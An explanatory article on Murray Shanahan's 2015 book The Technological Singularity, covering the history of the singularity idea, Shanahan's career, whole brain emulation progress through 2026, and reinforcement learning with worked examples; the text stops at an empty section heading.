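# Murray Shanahan's The Technological Singularity (2015)

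## The book, its author and the idea of a singularity

*The Technological Singularity* (2015), by Murray Shanahan, is a short introduction to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day overtake human intelligence, and to what could follow if it did. MIT Press published it on 7 August 2015 as a 272-page paperback, about 13 by 18 centimetres, in its Essential Knowledge series of primers. Shanahan was then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London.

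Shanahan uses "technological singularity" to mean a point at which AI, or enhanced human intelligence, overtakes ordinary humans and changes history beyond prediction. In a passage that John Wyatt quotes in his review for tech-human, *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan expects such an event to upset even people's understanding of what it is to be human, "through force of circumstances, real and present". According to the publisher's description, which Penguin Random House carries, Shanahan aims to investigate a range of scenarios and the questions they raise, whether the singularity is near, far off or impossible. Wyatt reports that Shanahan warns against both giving the impression that human-level AI is just around the corner and supposing that it will never come.

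Shanahan told Imperial College London that he hoped the book would be accessible to "anyone with a basic understanding of computers", including science students, IT professionals and members of the public interested in AI. When he started writing it a couple of years earlier, he said, only a few people knew the basic arguments, "even in the AI community".

Shanahan divides the book into seven chapters:

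1. *Routes to Artificial Intelligence* introduces general intelligence and the main ways of building it.
2. *Whole Brain Emulation* covers the first way, which is to copy a particular brain into a computer, neuron by neuron.
3. *Engineering AI* covers the other way, AI that engineers design from scratch.
4. *Superintelligence* deals with the step from a machine as clever as a person to one far cleverer.
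5. *AI and Consciousness* is about whether such a machine would have feelings or would only behave as if it had them.
6. *The Impact of AI* turns to the economy and society.
7. *Heaven or Hell* takes in the moving of human minds into computers, and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

Shanahan also supplies references and an index.

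### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the Turing test

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches a typical person across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else falls far short. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk for the website Edge, Shanahan (2018) defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, a definition he credited largely to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. On this view, an agent shows intelligence by adapting to a completely new kind of environment, not by repeating what it has practised.

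Shanahan told Imperial College London that nobody yet knew whether a human-level AI would resemble a human mind or would be "an alien sort of intelligence", and much of the book depends on the answer. An AI made by copying a brain should be fairly familiar, but one designed from scratch might not be.

Superintelligence is an intelligence that outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task.

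The Turing test is older than either term. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. In *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz (2016) wrote that Shanahan's account of AI begins with this test. Perkowitz noted that no machine had yet passed, and that Shanahan seemed to think one eventually would. Language models have since passed versions of the test in controlled trials. Passing a test of conversation does not by itself make them human-level AI in the sense above, which covers every intellectual task.

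### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied it to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, which suggested to von Neumann that humanity was heading for an "essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark concerns technology in general, not thinking machines in particular.

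I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea of a singularity. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and its successor could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He never used the word "singularity", according to Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*.

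Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the argument, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a widely read 1993 essay. He wrote in the essay that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, because technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought this could happen in several ways, including through superhuman computers, and having several possible routes made him more confident that it would. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

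The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In it, he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and described a future in which human and artificial intelligence merge. He expected the singularity in 2045.

These writers have somewhat different ideas of the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends existing trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines. This is hard to reconcile with Good's expectation of a sudden upswing at that moment, and harder still with Vinge's view that nobody could see beyond it.

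In *Satori Before Singularity*, a paper published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* three years before the book, Shanahan (2012) put the hypothesis much as Good had: rapid technological progress leads to a human-level AI, which designs a successor of much greater cognitive power, and a series of ever more intelligent machines follows. He would not count a machine as such a successor if people could get it simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

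The 2015 book's definition is broader and closest to Vinge's. It requires only that something overtake ordinary humans, whether machines or enhanced biological brains. Good's loop of self-improvement remains the main reason to think this could happen quickly. Judging by Perkowitz's account, processing speed is now important too, since an AI that runs faster than a brain and never sleeps is already on the way to superintelligence. As for Kurzweil's dates, the publisher's description mentions the middle of this century only as a prediction of "some singularity theorists".

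The meaning of the word has kept changing since. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun that year. Altman added that he saw one exponential curve with no single tipping point. That is closer to von Neumann's idea of accelerating progress than to Shanahan's idea of humans being overtaken, so readers who know the term from the headlines of 2026 will find that the book uses it more strictly.

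### From logic to brains to DeepMind

Shanahan took his first degree in computer science at Imperial in 1984 and his doctorate at Cambridge in 1988. He writes in *Biography*, a page on his university website, that until 2000 his work was in the tradition of classical, symbolic AI. Researchers in this tradition store knowledge in a machine as sentences in a logical language, and the machine reasons by drawing inferences from them. Shanahan named as his mentors Bob Kowalski of Imperial and John McCarthy, the American who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence".

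Shanahan specialised in the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a logical machine what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. A machine given only the rules that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position cannot conclude that a box painted blue is still blue after someone carries it into the garden. With M actions and N properties, the programmer would need almost M × N extra rules to close these gaps.

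Shanahan wrote about the frame problem in his first solo book, *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997), and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*. He regards the technical problem as more or less solved, but philosophers had identified a larger one, which is how a robot can tell which of its countless beliefs are relevant without going through them all. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard has to update its beliefs about the cup, and perhaps about a spoon that was resting in it, but it doesn't need to reconsider the date or the temperature of the room. People make such distinctions constantly, and the rules of logic do not explain how.

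That question led Shanahan to study the brain. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, an overview of his own work, he describes a 2005 paper he wrote with the psychologist Bernard Baars. Baars had proposed that the brain consists of many specialist processes that compete to broadcast information to all the rest through a shared channel, which he called a global workspace. If the brain works like this, no central reasoner has to search everything a person knows. Each process receives the broadcast and independently checks whether it has anything relevant to add.

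He had a second reason to leave symbolic AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained that the knowledge in such systems came from their engineers, when it should have come from a machine's own interaction with the world. Shanahan thought Brooks had a point. He moved into neuroscience and built computer models of brain networks, "throwing away the reputation I'd built in symbolic AI", as he said in the Edge talk. He also came to believe that thought is closely tied to embodiment, which means having a body, real or simulated, through which a mind senses and acts on the world. His 2010 book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* brought these ideas together and influenced the film *Ex Machina*, on which he was scientific adviser.

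Much of this background shows in *The Technological Singularity*. Shanahan had spent ten years modelling brains, so he was well placed to say what copying one would take. On the *Research* page of his university website, he also mentions a newer interest in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The book's chapter on engineered AI depends on the same idea of reward. He writes that he is interested in the singularity but subscribes to neither "alarmist" nor "evangelist" views.

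Shanahan joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2017 and kept his chair at Imperial part-time. A DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from scratch had impressed him some time before. When he ran it in his own laboratory, it played Space Invaders uselessly for hours before it became very good. He concluded that it had no real understanding of the game in terms of objects and rules, and he began to look for ways to combine the neural networks behind such programs with the symbolic methods of his youth. In the 2018 talk he still thought that the field was "a long way" from human-level AI. He is now a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his listed research interests include large language models.

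### The debate of 2014 and 2015

The subject became famous between the time Shanahan began writing the book and its publication. He attributed this partly to heavy investment in AI by companies such as Google and Facebook, and partly to films like *Her* and *Ex Machina*. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, also contributed a good deal. Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be very hard to control, and that failing to control it could be an existential catastrophe. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Futures*, found it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature.

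Well-known people also warned about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and guessed that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Perkowitz, who quotes them both, adds that Bill Gates shared the concern but that Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, did not. Horvitz thought people would keep control of the technology and benefit greatly from it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it.

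Shanahan took part in this debate. He sat on the external advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to humanity's survival. In December 2014 he told the BBC that AI researchers did not see such a threat as a substantial worry, that the public worried much more, and that the right level of concern was probably somewhere in between. He still thought it was a good idea for researchers to start on the problem straight away. He told Imperial the following year that, because the stakes were so high, "we need to start talking about [the consequences] now", even if human-level AI is decades away.

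## A mouse brain copied in software: the case for whole brain emulation

Shanahan's main example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, is a mouse brain. The case for emulation starts from one philosophical premise, and the rest of the argument is mostly about engineering.

The case for whole brain emulation rests on the premise that physical processes in the brain determine what people do. Shanahan, as quoted by Perkowitz, writes that there are "no causal mysteries, no missing links" between what people see, hear and touch and what they do and say. Light falls on the retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, neurons excite or inhibit other neurons, and some of them eventually make muscles contract. If that chain is complete, a device that went through the same steps from the same starting state would behave the same way, whether it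 was made of cells or silicon. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul also moves the body will reject the premise. The premise concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the copy would be conscious.

A brain might be entirely physical and still do something that no computer can calculate, so it doesn't follow at once that a computer could be the device. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fill this gap with the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute any function that a physical system can compute. They note that even if this is true, the computation might be too large to carry out in practice. Given the premise and the thesis, it is reasonable to conclude, as Perkowitz reports Shanahan does, that the obstacles to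 copying a brain are technological and not conceptual.

Any real copy would contain mistakes, and brains are sensitive to small changes. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference grows until the two versions behave quite differently. Shanahan accepts that an emulation would eventually drift from its original, according to Carlos Grande's *Whole brain emulation*, a reader's notes on the chapter. If the errors were small enough, though, an observer would see the emulation make the same decisions as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the errors with the noise already present in real brains. If the errors are smaller than the noise, the copy will do something the original might well have done, which is a weaker standard than making the same decisions and easier to defend.

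### Mapping, simulation and embodiment

Grande lists three stages. In the first, researchers map the brain finely enough to get a blueprint of its neurons and connections at one moment. A complete map is called a connectome. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories make one now. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron or merged two. The animal has to be dead, and the process destroys its brain. For a whole mouse brain, pictures at 10-nanometre resolution would take up about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes).

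Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and the synapses where they connect, but very little of their chemistry. The images don't show exactly which receptors a synapse has, for example, or how a cell's ion channels are distributed, and both affect how the neuron responds. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until they can see the synapses with a light microscope. Chemical labels stay in place, so this method could eventually map the wiring and the chemistry together.

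The second stage is to turn the blueprint into a simulation that runs in real time. Grande mentions the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for the way a neuron's voltage changes as charged atoms flow in and out of it. The main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current entering from outside, for example from other neurons. The remaining terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of its channels, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The quantities m, h and n vary between 0 and 1 as the channels open and close. The computer calculates the voltage a small fraction of a millisecond later, passes any spike on to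 the neurons downstream, and repeats the process. The values of g differ between kinds of neuron, and a wiring diagram doesn't contain them.

Neurons are slow, which makes them easier to simulate. A typical neuron takes a few milliseconds to fire twice, and in that time a 3-gigahertz desktop computer can perform more than ten million operations. But a mouse has tens of millions of neurons, so one processor working through them in turn couldn't keep up. In Grande's summary, Shanahan proposes using many processors at once, each simulating thousands of neurons. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that the video game industry had made cheap, suit this work. Titan, the most powerful computer of 2012, had 18,688 of them. Shanahan thought the best computers of the mid-2010s could simulate a whole mouse brain if the simulation didn't need too much physical detail and somebody had the blueprint.

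His view of the computing has held up well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons needs around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single GPU on sale in 2025 could do the arithmetic, but each has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven to hold the model. The estimate leaves out the time it takes to move signals between chips, which matters a good deal for larger brains.

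Size and electricity are harder problems. A human brain occupies a little over a litre and uses about 20 watts. Tianhe-2, the most powerful computer of 2013, took up 720 square metres and used 24 megawatts, over a million times as much power as a brain, so Shanahan considers neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons directly. A conventional computer performs hundreds of floating-point operations, and switches thousands of transistors, to calculate a few milliseconds of change in one neuron's voltage. In a neuromorphic chip, an analogue component behaves as the neuron would and uses far less power. Grande's notes also cover quantum-dot cellular automata, tiny semiconductor devices that could switch very fast, use very little power and fit together more densely than ordinary transistors.

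Shanahan's argument doesn't depend on either technology. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, point out that the same emulation could run on conventional processors or neuromorphic chips, because changing the hardware doesn't change the simulated network. Better chips would make an emulation cheaper and smaller.

The third stage is embodiment. A simulated mouse brain needs signals like those the original brain received from eyes, ears, whiskers and skin, and muscles, or something like them, to control. Wyatt reports that Shanahan considers both a robot and a virtual body in a virtual environment. The connection is easiest to make at the edge of the nervous system. Linssen and Lemmens note that the signals in peripheral nerves are simple and well understood compared with those deep in the brain, and that engineers already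 use them to control artificial limbs. They don't think an uploaded person could do without a body, because the parts of the brain that plan and judge are too closely connected to the parts that sense and move. In an interview with Bright in *The Brain and its Embodiment*, Shanahan took a similar view of animals but was less sure that every AI would need a body.

The body would also let researchers test whether the first two stages had worked. They could put the virtual mouse in a virtual maze and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. A difference would mean something was missing from the map or wrong in the equations.

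### From a mouse to a human

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 80 billion. Perkowitz gives this difference as the reason for starting with the mouse. Nobody in 2015 could copy a whole human brain, but computers could already handle one a thousand times smaller, and the main thing missing was a map of it. A mouse is also a mammal, with small versions of most of the structures in a human brain, so lessons from it should carry over better than lessons from a worm or a fly.

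Shanahan expected a working emulation of a mouse brain to "kick-start progress toward human-level AI". Engineers would then have to simulate billions more neurons and make qualitative improvements, such as adding modules for language. Wyatt describes this as a progressive upgrade, and reports that Shanahan thought AI with roughly a mouse's abilities would become feasible in the near term. According to Perkowitz, Shanahan recognised that the upgrade relied on unspecified future breakthroughs.

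I think the language module is the weakest part of the argument.

Emulation is attractive because researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it works. But a mouse brain has no language module to copy, so they would have to design one and connect it to billions of simulated neurons. That would require the understanding of cognition that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. If they scanned a human brain instead, they would need no theory of language, but they would need a much larger scan and would be copying a person.

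### The arithmetic of scale

A factor of a thousand sounds enormous, but it shrinks if computing power keeps doubling:

- 80 billion ÷ 70 million ≈ 1,140
- 1,140 ≈ 2 multiplied by itself ten times, so about ten doublings
- 10 doublings × 18 months = 15 years

On these figures, if a computer of 2015 could run a mouse brain, a computer of about 2030 could run a human one. This is an illustration, not Shanahan's forecast. The date depends heavily on the popular figure of 18 months for computing power to double. If each doubling took two years, it would take 20 years to get from mouse to human.

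The calculation also treats computing as only arithmetic. Researchers have run a basic model on the scale of a human brain using about 14,000 GPUs (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*). It took two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. The bottleneck was the speed of the connections between the GPUs, so faster arithmetic on each chip would not have removed it. The model matched a human brain only in size, because it used simplified biology and nobody has a human wiring diagram.

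The same arithmetic doesn't apply to mapping either, because the work depends on the brain's volume rather than its number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, 2,000 to 2,800 times as much as for a mouse. The 15 years also can't begin until there is a mouse emulation to scale up, and eleven years after the book there still isn't one.

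### The Oxford roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom covered much of the same material seven years before Shanahan, in more technical detail. Their roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Shanahan's three stages cover the same work as their five: scanning, interpreting the scans, simulating the neurons, simulating a body and simulating an environment.

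They are careful about the difference between an emulation and a simulation. Suppose that a brain is in state x(t) at time t. It receives input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same output for the same input. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or not.

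The roadmap is also the clearest source for the claim that nobody needs to understand a brain to copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of all the relevant low-level facts and the local rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment would be enough. A team could have all of this and still not know how the parts produce intelligence, just as an engineer can copy a computer program exactly without being able to read it.

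Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) is concerned with human brains from the start, and it distinguishes three levels of success. A brain emulation models the states and dynamics of a brain in fine detail. A mind emulation is accurate enough to produce the effects of having a mind, and a person emulation reproduces one particular mind. Shanahan's plan needs much less than a person emulation. If a simulated mouse behaved like a mouse but had lost everything the original had learned, it would be a poor copy, but it could still be a good start on building an AI.

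Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft. They adopted computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people who propose a technology that doesn't exist yet should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that could test them. The most important assumption concerns how much detail an emulation needs. It has to include every relevant property of the brain, and in 2008 nobody knew exactly which properties those were. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question unresolved. Their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

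### The worm and the Human Brain Project

Critics of emulation usually cite the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has around 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, after spending 15 years tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Forty years later there is still no convincing digital worm, and researchers have learned rather little from the diagram alone about how the worm's nervous system works. If a complete map is not enough to understand or copy the worm's nervous system, it may not be enough for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons.

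Part of this objection is misplaced, because Sandberg and Bostrom never claimed that a map would bring understanding, and Shanahan's argument doesn't need it to. But nobody has made an accurate copy of the worm either, which is a failure by emulation's own standard.

The best reply is that the early modellers needed more than the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals instead of spikes, and that researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of its ion channels. The builders of OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to fill in many values from other species. Recording from the neurons was difficult because the worm kept moving and changing shape, and researchers could not switch its neurons on with light until 2005.

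Later experiments showed that the diagram had left out a lot. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, about as many as it has neurons. Newer models do better. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body in a closed loop and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Schons still describes the worm models' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate.

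Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Researchers have finished connectomes of an adult female's brain and of an adult male's whole central nervous system. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. When they checked it against the circuits that real flies use for feeding and grooming, it predicted how the neurons in those circuits respond. So a wiring diagram can be much more useful in one animal than in another, and for some behaviours a simple model of each neuron is good enough. But these circuits control only a small part of what a fly does. Engineers have also built a virtual fly body, NeuroMechFly, which walks, grooms and flies, but by late 2025 they had not connected it to the simulated brain.

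The other standard objection is based on the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a ten-year budget of roughly €1 billion. Its goals were related to those of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to how the Human Brain Project was run and to its scientific approach, and many doubted that anyone knew enough to attempt a simulation on that scale. Schons concedes that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder than expected. One of its published models had 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a rat's brain.

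The protest is good evidence that a large simulation was premature, but weak evidence about whether one is possible. Blue Brain had no rodent connectome, so its builders had to make assumptions about how the neurons connected. Zanichelli and colleagues effectively agree with the critics about the order of work. They recommend collecting wiring, chemistry and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, finding out which details matter, and only then attempting a mammal. If they are right, the mouse brain emulation Shanahan describes should come later.

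This also complicates his division of obstacles into technological and conceptual ones. Nothing that happened with the worm suggests that copying a brain is impossible in principle. But which details to copy is a scientific question, and better microscopes and faster computers won't settle it without experiments.

### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

The table compares five species, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The fourth column gives the largest share of neurons that researchers have recorded at the same time with single-cell resolution.

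| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | about ten connectomes | 50% | Basic movement in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 80% | Swimming in response to visual motion, also in a robot |
| Fruit fly | over 127,000 | complete | 1% | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
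| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre | 2% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | over 80 billion | about one cubic millimetre | close to 0% | Human-sized test runs without human wiring |

The mouse matters most for Shanahan's scenario. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The map covers about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Software found the synapses, and people have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Models of the mouse brain have similar limits. One from 2020 covers about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex and fires much as the real tissue does, but its builders had to infer the connections from various other data.

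Cost is one reason for the slow progress. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to about $100, largely through faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons automatically. Mouse neurons are bigger and more tangled, and Schons estimates that they cost more than $1,000 each. At $1,000, a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. To map one for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about $14 per neuron. That may be possible, since the latest AI methods have reduced some of the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more.

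Recording brain activity may be a harder limit than imaging brain structure. Researchers can photograph a dead brain for as long as they like, but to record activity they need a living animal, and they have to get light or electrodes to neurons deep inside its head without harming it. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Schons thinks this may not happen for mice until late this century, if ever. Researchers emulating a mouse would therefore have to infer much of how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which they don't yet know how to do reliably. They hope to learn how from small animals, where they can measure neurons' behavior as well as their structure and chemistry.

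Shanahan's two conditions for simulating a mouse, a blueprint and a modest level of detail, have turned out to be the difficult part, while the computers arrived roughly on time. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at the low end. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem, so more money and staff could change these dates a lot.

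In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over other approaches to AI because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. AI has still advanced much faster than emulation. Large language models, trained on text rather than brain scans, already surpass people at many cognitive tasks, as Schons acknowledges, while the best digital worm has only recently begun to crawl.

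## A machine built from scratch to maximise reward

In the book's second route to AI, engineers design a machine without copying any particular brain. AI built this way pulled ahead of brain emulation. In a 2017 article for *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin report that Shanahan treats this route as reinforcement learning. A robot senses its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. It tries different strategies and gradually settles on those that bring the most reward.

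The reward function gives a number to each outcome and so defines what the AI seeks. For a chess program, it could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The method works the same way whatever the numbers measure. This makes it very general, but it also means a badly chosen reward function can produce behaviour nobody wanted.

### How reward leads to a choice

An action can affect rewards long after it is over, so the machine has to add up rewards over time. The usual quantity is the expected discounted reward:

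V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for each room it cleans and has enough charge left for one room. It can clean that room now, earn 10 points and stop with a flat battery. Or it can spend this step recharging, earn nothing, and then clean one room in each of the next two steps. There is a 20% chance that somebody will unplug the charger, in which case the second plan earns nothing at all. With γ = 0.9, the plans are worth:

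- Clean now: 10
- Recharge first: 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10) = 13.68

The robot should recharge first if the discount factor γ is above about 0.72 and clean straight away if it is below. With γ = 0.5, for example, recharging is worth only 0.8 × (5 + 2.5) = 6. The designer therefore influences the robot's behaviour by choosing both what earns points and how much future points count.

The 20% has to come from experience. If somebody has unplugged the robot during 10 of its 50 recharges, 20% is a sensible estimate. A world model is a very large collection of such predictions about what each action would probably lead to in each situation. A machine with a good world model can compare plans without carrying them out, so it can reject a plan that would make it fall down the stairs.

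*A path to AI* (2017) describes a design of this kind, based on an earlier architecture called Dyna. A simulator predicts the world, an actor proposes actions and a critic scores the results. Laboratories already had ways to build most of the other parts, but nobody had a good enough simulator, which some researchers thought was the missing link to general AI.

DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, did without a simulator. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it learned directly how much reward to expect from each move. Programs of this type keep an estimate, Q, for each move in each situation and adjust it after every attempt:

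new Q = Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

The reward just received is r, the estimate for the best next move is Q′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose Q is 4, the move earns 10 points and nothing follows. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises only to 4.6. It takes 24 such moves to bring it within half a point of 10. A higher learning rate would be faster, but a single lucky or unlucky result could distort the estimate.

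In a podcast interview, Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan called DQN "in a sense one of the very first general intelligences", because the same program could learn many different games from scratch. It was better than people at some games and rather bad at others. It was also extremely slow, as he had found in his own laboratory. He pointed out that a person playing Space Invaders works out almost immediately that the colour and shape of the invaders hardly matter, but the things they drop do. Shanahan saw this as the frame problem again, since the program had no quick way to tell what was relevant.

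### Common sense and creativity

Two Goodreads reviewers give some idea of what Shanahan found lacking in the AI of 2015. One, writing in Polish in 2019, explains that a champion chess algorithm would also have to recognise dog breeds and hold a spontaneous conversation to be comparable to a person. The other understood him to say that people can adapt to any problem, whereas existing AI could not create new solutions. These are paraphrases, but they agree with what Shanahan told Bright while he was writing the book, that general intelligence includes adapting to new tasks.

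Researchers usually discuss these two gaps as common sense and creativity. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (2025) defines common sense as the intuitive understanding of physical and social life that people develop when very young. For example, a toddler knows that a toy under a blanket is still there. *A path to AI* compares common sense to the way the brain fills in the eye's blind spot, because people constantly work out what they can't see from what they can. On this account, common sense is mostly prediction, so a machine would have it if its world model were good enough. Otherwise, the machine would have to learn from its own accidents.

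The problem is much older than the book and was still unsolved years later. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) counted humanlike common sense among the open challenges. She also described a cycle, beginning in the 1950s, of optimistic predictions and heavy investment followed by disappointment and funding cuts. She argued that one cause is that researchers understand so little about intelligence itself.

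Creativity seems harder to get from reward, because nobody can give points in advance for an idea that nobody has had. One answer is to reward learning itself. In the scheme that *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) describes, a machine earns reward whenever its predictions improve:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

If the machine's error in predicting a new pattern falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.4. A blank wall brings no reward because the machine already predicts it perfectly, and television static brings none because the machine can't learn to predict it. The machine therefore looks for things that are surprising but learnable, and moves on once it has learned them. The paper explains art in the same way, as the making of patterns that help the observer understand the world better. This explains curiosity well but creativity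 less convincingly, since a machine could learn a great deal that is new to it but of no interest to anyone else.

In 2016, a year after the book came out, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a machine built on reward, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the commentators, who later came to see it as a revolutionary idea. Shanahan told Y Combinator that top players had been exploring this kind of play ever since. The move is strong evidence that maximising reward can produce original moves, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most human problems lack.

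In 2021 DeepMind researchers made the much bolder claim, in *Reward is enough*, that maximising reward could by itself produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) objects that a real agent nearly always has several objectives, often in conflict, and somebody has to decide how to trade them off before there is a single number to maximise. It also notes that robots often need people to show them examples of good behaviour to learn efficiently. If so, part of the intelligence comes from the people and not from the reward. This second objection proved important, because the systems that made the most progress learned from an enormous number of human examples.

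### Siri, and whether intelligence needs a body

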